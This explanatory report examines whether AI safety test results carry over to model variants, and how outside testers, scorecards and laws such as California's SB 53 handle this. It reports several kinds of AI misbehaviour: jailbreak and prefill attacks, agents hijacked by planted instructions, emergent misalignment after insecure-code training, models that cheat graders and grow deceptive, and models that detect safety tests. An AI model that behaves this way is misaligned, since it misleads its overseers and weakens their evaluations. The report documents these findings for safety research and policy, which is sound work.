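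In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), Zhang, Lei and colleagues at the telecoms company China Unicom tested all six models in Chinese. They first used multiple-choice questions to see how well each model recognised risky content, then asked it risky questions and counted the harmful replies.

| Model | Recognised risky content, original | Recognised risky content, distilled | Harmful replies, original | Harmful replies, distilled |
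|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 51.5% | 54.4% | 15.8% | 7.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 70.0% | 66.5% | 7.1% | 3.0% |
| Llama 8B | 69.2% | 76.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 91.6% | 81.9% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 87.7% | 82.1% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Llama 70B | 87.4% | 82.6% | 6.9% | 3.5% |

Zhang and colleagues' results are mixed, although they describe an overall decline in safety. Four models got worse at recognising risky content and two got better. The rate of harmful replies fell in four models and rose in two. The only consistent change was in recognising discrimination, where all six models got worse, the 7B model by 25 points.

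The comparison also has a problem for the 14B and 32B models. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026), a Huawei study of 32 open models, notes that DeepSeek built these two from base versions of Qwen, which had never been chat assistants. China Unicom compared them with the finished chat versions. The two models may therefore never have had any safety training for distillation to remove. Anyone who relied on the chat versions' results to judge these models would still have been misled.

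The largest drop in the Huawei study was in the 70B model. Li and colleagues tested harmful requests with added text that imitated a model happily planning its answer. This attack worked on the original Llama 7.9% of the time and on the distilled model 58.6% of the time. They name the original as Llama 3.1 rather than 3.3, so the difference between those versions may explain part of the gap. Distillation can also make harmful answers less frequent. Under a similar attack, Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers 12.6% of the time, and a version that DeepSeek had distilled from a later R1 did so 7.5% of the time.

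Developers commonly turn a chat model into a reasoning model in one of three ways: distillation, training on worked examples of reasoning, or reinforcement learning. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared models made in all three ways with the chat models they came from. On prompts that tend to draw out offensive text, the average toxicity score was 17.7% for the chat models, 31.4% after reinforcement learning and 41.9% after training on worked examples. In a separate test of harmful requests, the safety score fell from about 80% for the chat models to about 20% for the distilled ones. Scores on a standard maths test rose from 49.8% to 70.8%, so a developer that looked only at maths would have missed the decline in safety.

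### Further training and emergent misalignment

Developers usually make coding editions by training a model further, which can weaken its safeguards even when the training data are harmless. *SafeGene* (2026) tested models from five families before and after training on ordinary tasks and found that the average success rate of attacks rose from 32.2% to 39.9%.

In work later published in Nature, Jan Betley and colleagues reported in February 2025 that narrow training can make a model misbehave broadly, an effect called emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o and several other models on about 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the data never mentioned. The trained model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also became hostile on subjects unrelated to code. When a user complained about her husband, it suggested baking him muffins laced with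 antifreeze.

According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code gave clearly misaligned answers to a selection of questions 20% of the time, and to a larger set 5.9% of the time. The original GPT-4o almost never answered this way. The lower figure is probably the better guide, because the researchers chose the smaller set for its interesting answers.

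The controls suggest that the apparent intent behind the code matters more than the code itself. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that training on secure code caused no misalignment, and neither did training on the same insecure answers when users had asked for insecure code for teaching purposes.

Open models are affected too. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses Qwen2.5-32B and its coding edition, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. One of its datasets was made up of answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but both caused some.

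Capability tests can miss all of this. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) repeated the insecure-code training on four models and scored their answers from 0 to 100, where higher is better. GPT-4.1 fell from 93.3 to 41.9 and Qwen3-235B from 93.1 to 61.0, yet none of the four models showed a detectable loss on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Training on secure code left GPT-4.1 at 93.6 but lowered Qwen3-235B by 11 points, to 82.1.

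These experiments don't mean that a typical coding edition is harmful, since no sensible developer would train a product on 6,000 security flaws. The effect is also less common than the headlines suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. In five of the seven training runs that produced it, stopping early would have prevented it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. An OpenAI study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), reversed the effect by training the affected model on 200 harmless examples.

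In another OpenAI experiment, closer to how developers train coding models, Wang and colleagues studied models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks, for instance by satisfying the grader without solving the problem. These models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, though not broadly malicious. Honesty therefore seems to be one of the first things to retest in a coding edition.

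The setting of the test also matters. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that GPT-4o models whose training mix included insecure code misbehaved more often when the prompt looked like programming work. An ordinary chat test could miss the problem in the setting where people would use the model. Quanta Magazine reports that GPT-4o mini showed no misalignment after the insecure-code training unless the researchers asked it for code.

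*SoK* (2025), which covers 17 variants of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, found that training on data unrelated to code led both models to write more code with security holes, although the code worked as well as before. A company that adapts a coding model to its customer service records would need to retest the security of the code the model writes.

### Quantised copies

Quantisation seems safe at 8 bits per weight, but results at 4 bits depend on who made the copy and how. This is true even though quantisation looks like the safest change, because it adds no training and barely affects ability.

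Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 45 quantised builds of six small models with their originals. In nine builds, text quality held steady or improved while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by at least 10 percentage points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods. The largest drop among the nine was 68 points, in a GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 1B. Refusal rates moved by no more than 3 points, according to an AI judge, in the 16 builds at 5, 6 or 8 bits in GGUF, a format many people use to run models at home.

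*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) found that quantization can raise or lower a model's rate of harmful responses. One test began the model's reply with the first few words of a compliant answer and checked whether the model continued it. The original Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content 18.0% of the time and the 4-bit copy 24.2%. But a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original. It also refused more harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks, so it had become more likely to refuse without getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

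The two studies also got conflicting results for Llama 3.2 3B. Kadadekar found that its AWQ and GPTQ builds refused over 20 points less often, while Kaya's standard 4-bit build complied less. They used different prompts and software, so both may be right. Kaya also shuffled the rounding errors from the 4-bit copies and added them back to the original weights. On average, these equally large errors had almost no effect. The particular pattern of rounding changed the model's behaviour, so a result for one 4-bit build can't stand for another.

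Kaya's method for comparing a copy with its original would work for any variant. Both models answer the same prompts, and the tester counts how many verdicts change in each direction. For Llama 3.2 3B, 67 of 400 verdicts changed: only the original complied in 54 cases, and only the copy did in 13. The difference, 41 out of 400, is the 10-point drop in compliance. Judging by single prompts would be misleading, because in one test verdicts changed on 3% to 10% of prompts even for 8-bit copies, while the overall rates stayed about the same.

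### Smaller and larger siblings

Small models are often easier to jailbreak. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) reports that jailbreaks worked 70.8% of the time on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, 51.2% of the time on the 7B model, and 12.6% of the time on the 72B model. Among Llama models, the rate fell from 65.6% at 1B to 17.4% at 70B. A developer that tested only the largest Qwen model and applied the result to the smallest would have underestimated the smallest model's failure rate by more than a factor of five.

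In the same study, the models ranked in the same order by failure rate with and without a jailbreak, and adding one multiplied each model's odds of failure by roughly 6 to 18. So a simple test with plain requests can show which siblings are weakest, but it is a poor guide to how often they fail when jailbroken. A model that fails 1% of plain requests might fail 5% to 15% with a jailbreak.

Li and colleagues found no consistent effect of size, though in most of the families they tested, including Qwen and Llama, the larger models were more vulnerable. They judged each model by the attack that worked best on it, which may explain part of the disagreement. It would be unwise to assume that a small model is either more or less vulnerable than its larger siblings.

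Emergent misalignment also seems to affect large models more. Schreiber and Goldstein found it consistently in only two open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. A developer that tested a training recipe on a small model and saw no harm could still make its flagship model misaligned by using the same recipe.

### Reasoning on and off

Switching reasoning on can change a model's answers even though the weights stay the same. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) tested three sizes of Qwen3 on 2,000 harmful prompts. With reasoning on, the share of harmful answers rose from 35.4% to 41.4% for the 8B model, from 32.3% to 35.6% for the 14B model and from 30.9% to 41.5% for the 32B model.

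*SafeRBench* (2025) found a different pattern in the same family. Reasoning made the smallest and largest Qwen3 models riskier but the middle sizes safer. The studies used different prompts and scoring methods, and together they give no rule for predicting reasoning's effect on safety from a model's size.

The measured effect of reasoning on safety depends heavily on how responses are scored. Li and colleagues report that reasoning roughly tripled Qwen3-32B's rate of unsafe responses, from 7.0% to 21.9%. But they counted a response as unsafe if the model wrote something harmful in its reasoning, even if it then refused. In final answers alone, the rate rose to 13.3%, slightly less than double. GLM-4.5-Air's rate of harmful final answers fell with reasoning, from 14.9% to 9.1%.

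Reasoning also helped against attacks that supply the start of the model's answer. The strongest version of this attack worked on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B 35.2% of the time in fast mode and never in slow mode. Anyone who tested only the slow mode would have missed this weakness.

Some traits are shared across siblings. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how models judge the reliability of sources, found that Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 4.5, as well as Qwen3-32B, were about as easily persuaded by specious numbers as by plausible ones. Reasoning did not cause or remove this weakness. Testers who find a flaw in one model therefore have good reason to look for it in its siblings, though a clean result for one model is not a good reason to skip testing the others.

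### Which results carry over?

The argument works best for dangerous knowledge. Even a willing model can't explain a step in making a weapon if it doesn't know that step. Less capable models also tend to give less useful help when they misbehave. In the phishing test from *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, an AI grader rated social engineering skill from 0 to 5. Llama 3.3 scored 1.61, the distilled 70B model 1.96 and the full R1 2.89.

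But the developer has to measure the variant's knowledge, because a small size or low price proves little. Amazon's cheap Nova 2 Lite matched its old flagship on most knowledge tests, and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash was better at hacking than the larger V4-Pro. The test should also give the variant every advantage a determined user would have. xAI did this well with Grok Code Fast 1, removing the safeguards and giving the model tools in the expectation that this would raise its scores.

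These tests take little work to run, since many of them are multiple-choice. If they show that a variant is clearly weaker than the flagship, the developer can reasonably rely on the flagship's results from more laborious tests, such as a study with hundreds of participants.

Refusals and jailbreak resistance carry over much less well. One likely reason is that, as Kaya notes, a refusal depends heavily on the first few words of a reply, so a slight change there can turn a refusal into compliance or the reverse. Knowledge is spread more widely and is harder to disturb.

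Fewer independent studies compare siblings on honesty or hijacking, so the evidence comes mostly from developers' own cards. That evidence, which includes the Grok results and Meta's finding that Muse Spark was less honest when several agents worked together, points to the same conclusion. How easily someone can hijack a model also depends on its tools and on what it reads, which often differ between a chat model and a coding edition even if they share weights.

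### What to test again, and what to publish

A developer should rerun quick behavioural tests whenever the weights, instructions or settings change. It should reuse results only from resource-intensive studies of dangerous capabilities, and only when a quick test shows that the variant is less capable than the model studied.

| Change | Tests to rerun | What can carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller size | Refusals, jailbreaks, honesty, hijacking; quick knowledge tests | Large weapons studies, if the variant scores clearly lower |
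| Distillation | The same, compared with both the teacher and the starting model | The same |
| Further training, including coding editions and dated updates | The same, in chat and in the intended setting; hacking ability; security of its code | Weapons studies, if knowledge scores haven't risen |
| Quantisation to 4 bits or fewer | Refusals and jailbreaks for each build; a short check of honesty and hijacking | Results on dangerous knowledge |
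| Quantisation to 8 bits | A short check of refusals | Most results |
| More or less reasoning | Dangerous abilities at the highest setting; behaviour at the lowest and highest | Little about behaviour |
| New price or speed only | None | Everything |

The row on 8-bit copies is based on studies of small models, so a developer with a very large model should treat it as provisional. The last row applies only when the weights, instructions and filters are all identical, as they appear to be for Grok 4.7 and Grok 4.7 Fast.

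The results would fit in a one-page addendum containing:

- the variant's exact name, release date and checkpoint, with its numerical precision and reasoning settings
- the model it came from and what the developer changed
- the instructions, filters and tools that the model had during each test
- the variant's score on each test beside the original's, with the number of questions and the judge
- any test that the developer skipped, with the earlier result it relies on and the reason
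- anything that got worse, and what the developer did about it

A test with few questions can detect only large changes. With 400 prompts, Kaya could be confident of a 10-point shift in Llama 3.2 3B but not of a 3.8-point shift in Qwen3-4B. A developer should also decide in advance how large a change would trigger fuller testing, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5 Pro, so that it isn't tempted to explain away whatever it finds.

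Comparing builds with the originals doesn't require a large team. Kaya and Kadadekar each wrote their study alone, and between them they compared dozens of builds.

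## Who tests variants that their developers do not document?

Microsoft, several governments and rival AI companies have tested models whose developers published little or nothing about safety, including two Grok models for which no safety results from xAI are known. But outside testers tend to choose the most capable or most popular models, so academics may be the only people who examine a small distilled model or a coding edition. Public scorecards are less detailed because they grade a whole company or one model from each family.

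### Microsoft's warnings about Grok

Microsoft sells access to many developers' models through its cloud service, Azure, and tested the version of Grok 4.1 Fast that answers without reasoning. On the model's Azure catalogue page, *grok-4-1-fast-non-reasoning*, Microsoft reports that its tests found the model "less safe than other models evaluated and offered through Azure Direct", the part of the catalogue that Microsoft manages itself. The model was more likely to produce harmful content, such as hateful or violent text or text that glorifies self-harm, and jailbreaks were more likely to succeed.

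Microsoft requires customers to add safety instructions to the system prompt and to run its content filter, Azure AI Content Safety. It warns that these safeguards "will probably not mitigate all the risks" and tells customers to run their own tests before launching a product.

Microsoft's entry for Grok 4.3, which lists the model as a preview, contains the same finding and requirements. There are no known results from xAI for either model, so these warnings are the best public evidence about them. They are also fairly credible, because Microsoft earns money when customers choose Grok. It could sell those customers another model instead, but companies rarely publish warnings like this about products they sell.

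The text of the entries gives no failure rates and doesn't name the models that did better, although it refers readers to a chart of jailbreak results. Microsoft describes Grok 4.3 as having "always-on reasoning", whereas Amazon lets customers switch the reasoning off. Microsoft's finding may therefore not apply to Amazon customers who switch it off.

Microsoft words its warning about the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast differently. On a separate page, *Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning*, it calls Grok 4.1 "less aligned" than other models and reports lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. Microsoft also adds a safety prompt that customers can't disable, so the model may behave better on Azure than when bought from xAI.

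It's hard to tell which model this second warning describes. The warning names "Grok-4.1" rather than the Fast edition, and other parts of the page seem to come from the sibling model's entry. One passage advises customers to switch to the reasoning variant for deeper analysis, although the page is about that variant. Microsoft may have tested both versions, or tested one and reused the text.

A page without a warning isn't evidence that the model passed testing. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* (2025) repeats xAI's figures, including the 47% dishonesty rate, but reports no findings by Microsoft. It is unclear whether Microsoft has published similar warnings about any Llama, DeepSeek or Qwen models.

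### The US government's tests of DeepSeek

The most detailed government tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, re-established the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025. By December 2026 NIST had changed the abbreviation to CAISSI.

CAISI published its first big report on Chinese models on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and other agencies.

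In the hijacking test, agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than the US frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives slightly different jailbreak figures, 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the US models, perhaps because its figures cover only some kinds of request.

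NIST gives the figures for R1-0528 because it was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so V3.1, which came out three months later, must have done worse. When DeepSeek pointed the name "deepseek-reasoner" at V3.1, customers who used that name therefore got a less secure model.

The versions also differed in hacking ability. In a later report, CAISI lists scores on the Cybench hacking challenges of 16.7% for R1, 35.5% for R1-0528 and 40.0% for V3.1. R1-0528 scored more than twice as high as R1, although DeepSeek presented it as an update to that model.

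### Objections to the DeepSeek report

CAISI's evaluation can be criticized as political, since the government's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and Lutnick calls them "adversary AI" in the NIST announcement. His conclusion that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted" is broader than the tests support. All four US models came from OpenAI or Anthropic, and none from xAI or Meta. xAI's own tests that summer had found that planted instructions hijacked Grok Code Fast 1 in more than a quarter of attempts. Those tests were different from CAISI's, so the rates aren't comparable, but xAI's results show that choosing an American model didn't guarantee a secure agent.

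A more technical objection is that the 94% figure describes R1-0528 without the risk-control system that DeepSeek adds in its app. TechRepublic notes that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on local machines instead of using DeepSeek's service. In DeepSeek's tests of R1, the risk-control system greatly reduced unsafe answers to jailbreaks. GPT-5 and Opus 4 have closed weights, so CAISI could only have tested them with whatever protections their developers left on.

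The comparison is therefore a good guide for a company that downloads the model and runs it without a filter, but a poor one for people who use DeepSeek's app. The filters may not explain the whole gap. If CAISI included OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is also an open-weight model, in the US figure, at least one model resisted jailbreaks far better than DeepSeek's without a filter. DeepSeek's own jailbreak results for R1 without the filter were nearly as bad as CAISI's, which also suggests that CAISI's result was roughly right.

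### Later tests of Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM

CAISI has since become much faster, but it doesn't run the same tests each time. The last column of this table leaves out general skills such as maths and coding.

| Model | Release | CAISI's report | Lag | Results related to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 253 days | Hijacking, jailbreaks, hacking, censorship |
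| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 125 days | The same |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 40 days | The same |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 days | Hacking, censorship |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (preview) | 24 April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 7 days | Hacking |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 days | Hijacking, jailbreaks, refusals, hacking |
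| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 days | Hacking, and whether safeguards prevent it |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 34 days | Hacking, at least |

CAISI did not report hijacking or jailbreak results for Kimi K2 Thinking. It found that the model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English. The chart of these results includes Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B, but there is no known CAISI report on the security of any Qwen model.

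CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4-Pro is mainly useful as a check on DeepSeek's claims about the model's ability. In DeepSeek's own benchmarks, the model was roughly level with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were about two months old. CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, and two of them were not public, so DeepSeek couldn't have picked the ones that suited its model. The report doesn't cover hijacking, jailbreaks or the smaller V4-Flash.

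CAISI tested DeepSeek V4's security in July as a comparison model in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the fullest of the later reports. CAISI notes that Z.ai had reported no results of its own on hacking, agent security or safeguards.

To test hijacking, CAISI put each model in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, and hid attacks in them. It tried 31 publicly available attacks on each model, then tested the most effective one on new scenarios. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also used an automated system that keeps searching for attacks tailored to one model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these longer than the other open models, including Kimi K2.6, but not as long as closed US models.

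The refusal results depended heavily on how the tester asked. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that had no openly malicious purpose but involved building working attacks on a browser component, even though each task could run to 300 messages. A tester who used only the 30 requests would have greatly overestimated the safeguards.

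In this report CAISI addresses the objection about filters by explaining that the US models in the security tests had the same safeguards as the public versions, that the open models had no added filters, and that Z.ai's service might give different results. It also tested an 8-bit copy of GLM-5.2, because that seems to be what Z.ai serves. To check the copy, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's benchmark scores. Those benchmarks measure ability rather than refusals, but 8-bit rounding probably has little effect on refusals.

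UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published their joint test of Kimi K3 a week after the model's launch and four days before its weights were due. They ran only a selection of hacking tests because of the way Moonshot was hosting the model. One was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest US models averaged 28.5 steps. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

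### Three public scorecards

Scorecards cover more companies than these tests, but not more variants. The best known are the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much developers disclose, and the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades companies' safety practices. The table gives their latest results for four developers.

| Developer | Model in the Transparency Index | Transparency score (out of 100) | Safety Index, overall | Safety Index, risk assessment | Safety Index, current harms |
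|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 | F | D- | F |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 | D+ | D+ | D- |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 32 | F | F | D- |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 | 26 | D- | F | C- |

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies. The average score fell from 58 to 40 in a year and Meta's fell from 60 to 31, though Stanford University (2025) notes that the criteria had changed. The scores for DeepSeek and Alibaba come from a weak source, the blog post *Do know about the AI transparency index?*, but they are consistent with Stanford's statement that both companies finished in the bottom half.

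The index in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) assesses each company on one model or family. Meta wrote its own report on Llama 4, while the index's researchers wrote the reports on xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba from the information they could find.

This choice distorts the results for xAI and DeepSeek in opposite directions. The index used Grok 3, which had no known card, so a reader who took the 14 as a score for Grok in general would have missed the four cards xAI had published by December 2025. For DeepSeek, it used R1, the company's best-documented model, so the score doesn't reflect the lack of known safety results for the models distilled from R1.

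A transparency score also doesn't measure safety. The first 26 indicators in Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* cover training data, computing power and energy use. xAI earned one point on them, for disclosing that it trained Grok 3 on its own computers. Knowing how much electricity Grok 3 used wouldn't help customers judge whether it resists jailbreaks. Releasing weights doesn't guarantee a good score either. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* calls DeepSeek and Meta "quite opaque" despite their open models.

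The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index*. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Most of the grades are for the company, but the risk assessment grade concerns tests of "current flagship models". A developer that tested its flagship thoroughly and nothing else could therefore still get a good grade in the category that matters most for variants.

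The overall grade can also hide differences between companies. Alibaba finished above xAI overall and did better on current harms, which includes independent benchmarks of how safely models behave, but xAI did better on risk assessment, which rewards companies for testing their models. This fits the companies' own documents, since xAI has published far more test results than Alibaba, and many of those results were bad.

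The Future of Life Institute also credits Alibaba with "more transparent disclosure of misalignment propensity than its peers". So Alibaba may have published more than the Qwen3-4B results about how its models behave, though the institute's summary doesn't name a model.

Some of the indicators have little to do with testing. One gives credit for answering the Future of Life Institute's own survey, which Meta did and xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. The evidence also stops at 3 June 2026. For example, the institute criticises xAI for having no data on whether its models can do AI research, but xAI published such results in its next cards that summer. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) sensibly warns that the grades don't certify how safely any individual model performs.

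AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's watchdog project, also assesses companies rather than individual variants. But Stein-Perlman found Grok Code Fast 1's breach of xAI's dishonesty limit by reading that model's own card, and a single grade for xAI would not have revealed it. A scorecard could show gaps within a model family by also counting how many members have safety results. For Qwen3, the count would be one of the eight original sizes.

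### What outsiders can and can't do with open weights

When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can test it without asking permission. At least three groups tested GLM-5.3 within three months. CAISI assessed its hacking ability in September. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation on 30 October, which found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

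The third set of testers worked for Anthropic, which sells a competing model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has an interest in that result, but GLM-5.3's weights are public, so a sceptic can rerun that model's half of the comparison. Nobody outside xAI could test a closed Grok model in the same way.

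Open weights also settle the question of which checkpoint a tester used, because an outsider who downloads the weights has the released model.

Time is the biggest limit on outside testing. CAISI's report on V3.1 took only 40 days, but DeepSeek replaced the model with V3.1-Terminus eight days before the report came out and released V3.2-Exp one day before it. If a test finds a serious problem in an open model, the developer can't recall the copies people have downloaded. CAISI also notes that people who run open models themselves can remove the refusals entirely, so a determined user could get at least as much from a model as CAISI's tests show.

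Outsiders also test only a few variants. CAISI has published no known results for R1's distilled models or V4-Flash. In early December 2026, GLM-5.3 was still the newest Chinese model in NIST's list of publications, although DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba had all released newer ones. Testers also can't easily work out which variants matter most. In a joint report on Chinese open-weight models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American companies already use them widely but that much of this use is hard to track. For example, a popular 4-bit copy of a small Qwen model could be running in thousands of products without any tester knowing.

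Testers can't see how a developer trained a model, even if they have its weights. CAISI could establish that V3.1 was less secure than R1-0528, but not whether DeepSeek had changed the safety data, left some of it out or not noticed the decline. DeepSeek could find out by testing the checkpoints it saved during training, which it hasn't released.

Some models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports Neo Research's finding that models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can tell when someone is evaluating them. CAISI's July report used both as comparison models. If they behaved better because they recognised the test, their real security could be worse than CAISI measured.

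## What do laws and voluntary commitments require for a variant?

Outside testers choose which models to examine, so a variant that nobody picks may go untested unless a rule requires testing. No current law or commitment requires a public safety report for every variant. California's law covers modified versions of the largest models but lets developers decide which changes matter. The European Union's rules cover much smaller models, but most of the safety evidence goes to a regulator. China requires tests of public chatbots but doesn't publish the results.

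### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text. The act applies to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of training data. Qwen3-32B probably took the most computing of the eight original Qwen3 sizes, because it uses all its parameters for every token. With about 36 trillion tokens of training data, the estimate is 7 × 10²⁴ operations, about a fourteenth of SB 53's threshold. The law therefore doesn't apply to any of the eight.

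Under SB 53, developers have to count the computing used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification toward the threshold for a frontier model. If xAI makes a coding edition by training a frontier Grok further, the edition is also a frontier model, however little computing the extra training used. A small model trained from scratch is covered only if its own training passes the threshold. SB 53 doesn't specify whether the computing used to train a teacher model counts toward the total for a model distilled from it. It probably doesn't count, because the developer hasn't modified the teacher.

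Under the act, releasing a frontier model's weights counts as deploying it, so open models are not exempt. But someone who downloads those weights and makes a 4-bit copy has no duties, because the act covers only those who used that much computing themselves.

A developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A model card can serve as the report. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions, none of which is a safety result.

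Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliated companies, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. A company could comply without publishing anything about jailbreaks, self-harm or ordinary hijacking. Since the act requires only summaries, a description like Amazon's for Nova 2 Pro might be enough.

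Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Developers below the revenue threshold have to publish the basic report, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them.

### Who decides what is "substantially modified"?

SB 53 requires large developers to explain, in a published safety framework, how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", which leaves developers a lot of freedom, but outsiders should at least be able to compare a decision with the company's own rule.

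xAI has published no such rule in its frameworks. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), updated on 30 December, states that it complies with SB 53. But on publishing results, xAI says only that it "may" share them with "relevant audiences" after "new major releases". In the version that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI lists the release of an updated model as a point at which it "may" run smaller evaluations, which is about testing rather than publication. On this requirement, xAI appears to fall short of the law.

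California already had a definition of "substantial modification" that it could have used. It appears in AB 2013, a separate law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data and that xAI has sued to block (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). AB 2013 defines a substantial modification as any new version or update that materially changes how a system works or performs, including through fine-tuning. Grok 4.6 would almost certainly meet that definition.

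SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. The Information drew attention to this requirement when it reported that Grok Code Fast 1 had broken xAI's dishonesty limit. The law was not yet in effect when that model launched, but xAI kept the limit in its December framework, so the limit was legally binding on covered models in the first half of 2026. In that period xAI launched Grok 4.20, which scored 27% on a modified test, and Grok 4.3, which has no known score.

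A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish a justification. xAI removed both of its numerical limits in June without explaining why in the new framework, although it may have done so elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticises several companies' updated frameworks for sometimes lacking quantitative thresholds.

In an early complaint under SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of releasing the coding variant GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Fortune (2026) that a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because companies only have to adopt a plan of their choice and be honest about it. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was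 committed to enforcing the state's laws but did not say whether it would investigate.

### Did the six days before Grok 4.5's card break the law?

xAI launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026 and dated its model card 14 July. For that delay to be a breach, five things would have to be true.

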